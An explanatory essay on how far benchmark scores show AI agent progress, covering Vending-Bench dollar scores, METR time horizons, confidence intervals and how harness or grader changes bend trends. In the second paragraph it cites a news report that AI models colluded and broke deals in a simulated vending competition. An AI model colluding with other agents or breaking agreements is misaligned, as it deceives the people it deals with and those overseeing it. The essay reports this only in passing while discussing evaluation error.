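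The same page has separate lines for Chinese models, which gain $1,047 a month, and Western ones, which gain $822. It puts the Chinese lag at about 111 days and projects that the lines will cross in October 2027. At $822 a month, a lag of 111 days is a gap of about $3,000, which would close at $225 a month. If the true Western gain were $100 a month higher, closing the gap would take 24 months instead of 13. The projection assumes that both groups keep improving at a constant rate.

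Histories assembled from news reports can contain simpler mistakes. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5's average in a contest between three agents as $11,182, which is exactly its average on the leaderboard for agents working alone. Competition changes prices and sales, so a chart that mixed results from the two tests would be misleading. Andon Labs' own leaderboard describes GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 as an average of five runs, but a chart in its September post describes it as an average of six.

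### Why dollars do not give a rate of capability growth

The $63,000 that Epoch AI cites as the yield of a strong human strategy is a calculated figure. Andon Labs worked out that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days of the year, which comes to about $63,000 with the $500 of starting money. Gemini 4 Carbon reached 26 percent of that target, but a 10 percent error in the $206 would move the target by more than $6,000.

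If the best balance keeps growing by $822 a month, it will reach the target in the summer of 2031. But the balance roughly doubled between February and September 2026, and if it keeps doubling at that pace, it will reach the target in early 2028. Five record scores are too few to show which curve is right, and nothing in Andon Labs' simulation suggests that growth should be linear or exponential.

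Equal gains in skill do not bring equal gains in dollars. Suppose an agent sells 40 drinks a day at $2.50 each. If it pays $1.80 per drink, it makes $26 a day after the $2 daily fee, or about $9,500 a year. If it learns to bargain the price down to $1.10, it makes $54 a day, or about $19,700 a year. Better bargaining alone has doubled the score, with no change in the agent's memory, planning or record-keeping. Once the agent is paying the lowest price that suppliers will accept, better bargaining no longer raises the score.

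These numbers are invented, but purchase prices do matter a great deal in the benchmark. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 paid 40 percent more than other models for the same goods, so its low balance partly reflects its bargaining. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the agent's instructions also mention a cost of $100 per million output tokens, so a model may gain by writing less.

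Agents can also improve by becoming cheaper to run, which the highest score alone does not show. A simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol earned 93 percent as much.

Dollar scores are even harder to interpret in Andon Labs' newer test with real online businesses, where an agent that did nothing would have come first. Faisal reports that the winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, spent $65 per business on advertising, which lowered its score. If future models lose less money on this test, they may be better at business or may just spend less.

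### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The agent may take much less or much more time than the human.

METR estimates how long each task takes a person and then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. If the curve uses the logarithm of human time, it can take this form:

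P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. If the horizon is 12 hours and b is 0.6 (an assumed value), the agent would complete 75 percent of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80 percent only for tasks that take a person about 70 minutes or less, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand over a day and a half of work and expect the agent to finish it.

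*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The two point estimates imply a doubling every two months. The low end of the interval implies almost no improvement, and the high end implies a doubling every 20 days. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this range suggests, because both models attempted the same tasks, but two models released so close together are still far too few to measure a growth rate.

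Cotra, who works at METR, gives three reasons why the interval had become so wide. METR's collection had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones. The human times for long tasks were more often guesses than measurements. The best models were passing most of the tasks, so the collection could barely distinguish between levels of ability in their range.

That last problem affects the top of the interval most. An agent's successes on five-hour tasks are good evidence that its horizon is at least a few hours. To set an upper limit, METR needs tasks long enough for the agent to fail often. Without them, the fitted curve reaches 50 percent only beyond the data, and a small change in its slope moves that point a long way. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks, and most of Opus 4.6's interval lies above that.

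The choice of tasks can also change the estimate. About 15 percent of METR's tasks were public. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that excluding them reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent but made little difference to other models' 50 percent horizons. The drop came from the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and METR thought those scores looked legitimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, argues that public task topics make it easy for AI companies to raise their horizons, sometimes by accident. It also criticizes how much of the 2025 discussion of AI was dominated by 14 prompts. An agent that passes 7 of 14 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 23 to 77 percent.

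### How much the uncertainty affects METR's trend

Some errors change every horizon by the same factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be. On a logarithmic scale, the whole line moves up without changing slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalyzing METR's data. METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact. The reanalysis accounted for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and times that METR had estimated because nobody succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the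 doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose the measured horizon doubles four times in 20 months, or every five months. If especially fast people did the longest tasks in half the time an ordinary expert would need, the final horizon should be twice the measured one. It would then have doubled five times in those 20 months, or every four months.

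Random errors in the human times can also affect the growth rate. They make the fitted curve flatter, because some tasks labeled long are really short, and some labeled short are really long. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50 percent success at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon. METR expects this to affect mainly the most capable models, which would make the end of the trend too high. Their horizons should be reduced by about 30 percent according to one method, but METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent.

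A constant doubling time may not mean constant progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes and rose much more steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without an unusual jump in ability.

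*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on version 1.1 of the measure, says METR also added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After the update, the post puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newer models may have improved faster, but the new tasks could also account for part of the difference. Fitting the trend for the same models on both sets of tasks would separate the two explanations.

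In November 2026, METR released another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities continue to grow exponentially. The models did less well where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

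These results limit what we can conclude from the trend about office work. METR's evidence for fast growth is strongest on tasks that a program can check, and Xu and colleagues kept their office tasks fairly simple so that programs could grade them. An earlier METR follow-up also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading a computer screen than for software and research tasks. The horizon for programming can therefore double quickly while agents still score low on a benchmark full of web pages and spreadsheets.

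### Errors that blur a trend and errors that bend it

Chance blurs a trend, and more data makes it clearer. Suppose a research team tests one new agent every three months for a year, five in all, on the 175-task benchmark. If each score has a standard error of s and comes from month tᵢ, the slope of the line through the scores has a standard error of

s/√Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average month. With one run per agent and an s of 2.4 points, the error in the slope is about 3 points a year. Four runs per agent would halve it.

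Now suppose the team upgrades its harness before the third test, and the new version adds 5 points to every later score. The upgrade adds 6 points a year to the measured trend, even if the models have not improved. This error is twice the chance error from single runs, and more runs would not reduce it.

Other changes can bend a trend in the same way:

- A repaired grader can raise scores suddenly, as on CORE-Bench. If evaluators regrade only the newest models, the repair will look like progress.
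- A new model for the simulated people can push scores up or down, as on τ-bench.
- Selective reporting usually makes progress look faster. A company may publish a new model's score only if it beats the old one, and a chart of records leaves out disappointing releases. But evaluators also skip models that cost too much to test, which can make progress look slower.
- Newer models may know more about the benchmark. Training on public tasks can raise their scores, while Claude Fable 5.2's memory of the Vending-Bench paper seems to have lowered its score.

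These errors can raise or lower scores, so a flat trend is no more reliable than a steep one. A stricter grader or a more difficult simulated customer can hide a real gain if it is introduced at the same time as a better model.

### Combining score histories with experiments

A leaderboard covers far more models than any controlled experiment. Vending-Bench 2's 63 entries include releases that did worse than their predecessors, which an experiment on three or four models could easily miss. Old scores are also the only evidence left for many retired models. A leaderboard also shows the combined effect of better models, better harnesses and lower prices, which is what a company gets when it replaces last year's agent with this year's.

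But a leaderboard can't separate those causes, because they change together. Experiments can, by changing one and holding the rest fixed, as in the harness swap on CORE-Bench. Their results, though, apply only to a few agents at one time. A harness that adds 5 points to today's models may add nothing to next year's, so we can't correct every later score by subtracting 5 points.

Evaluators can combine the two methods by keeping one open-weight agent as a reference and rerunning it, unmodified, whenever they change any part of the benchmark. Running a second reference agent would help them see whether the change affects all models equally.

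In a long simulation, even this takes many runs. If the reference agent's balance varies as much as GPT-6 Astra's, and Andon Labs' ± figures are standard errors, five runs before a change and five after it could reliably detect only shifts of about $4,300 or more. Detecting a shift of $1,500 would take about 40 runs before and 40 after. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $104 a run, 40 runs cost about $4,200, roughly as much as five runs with GPT-6 Astra.
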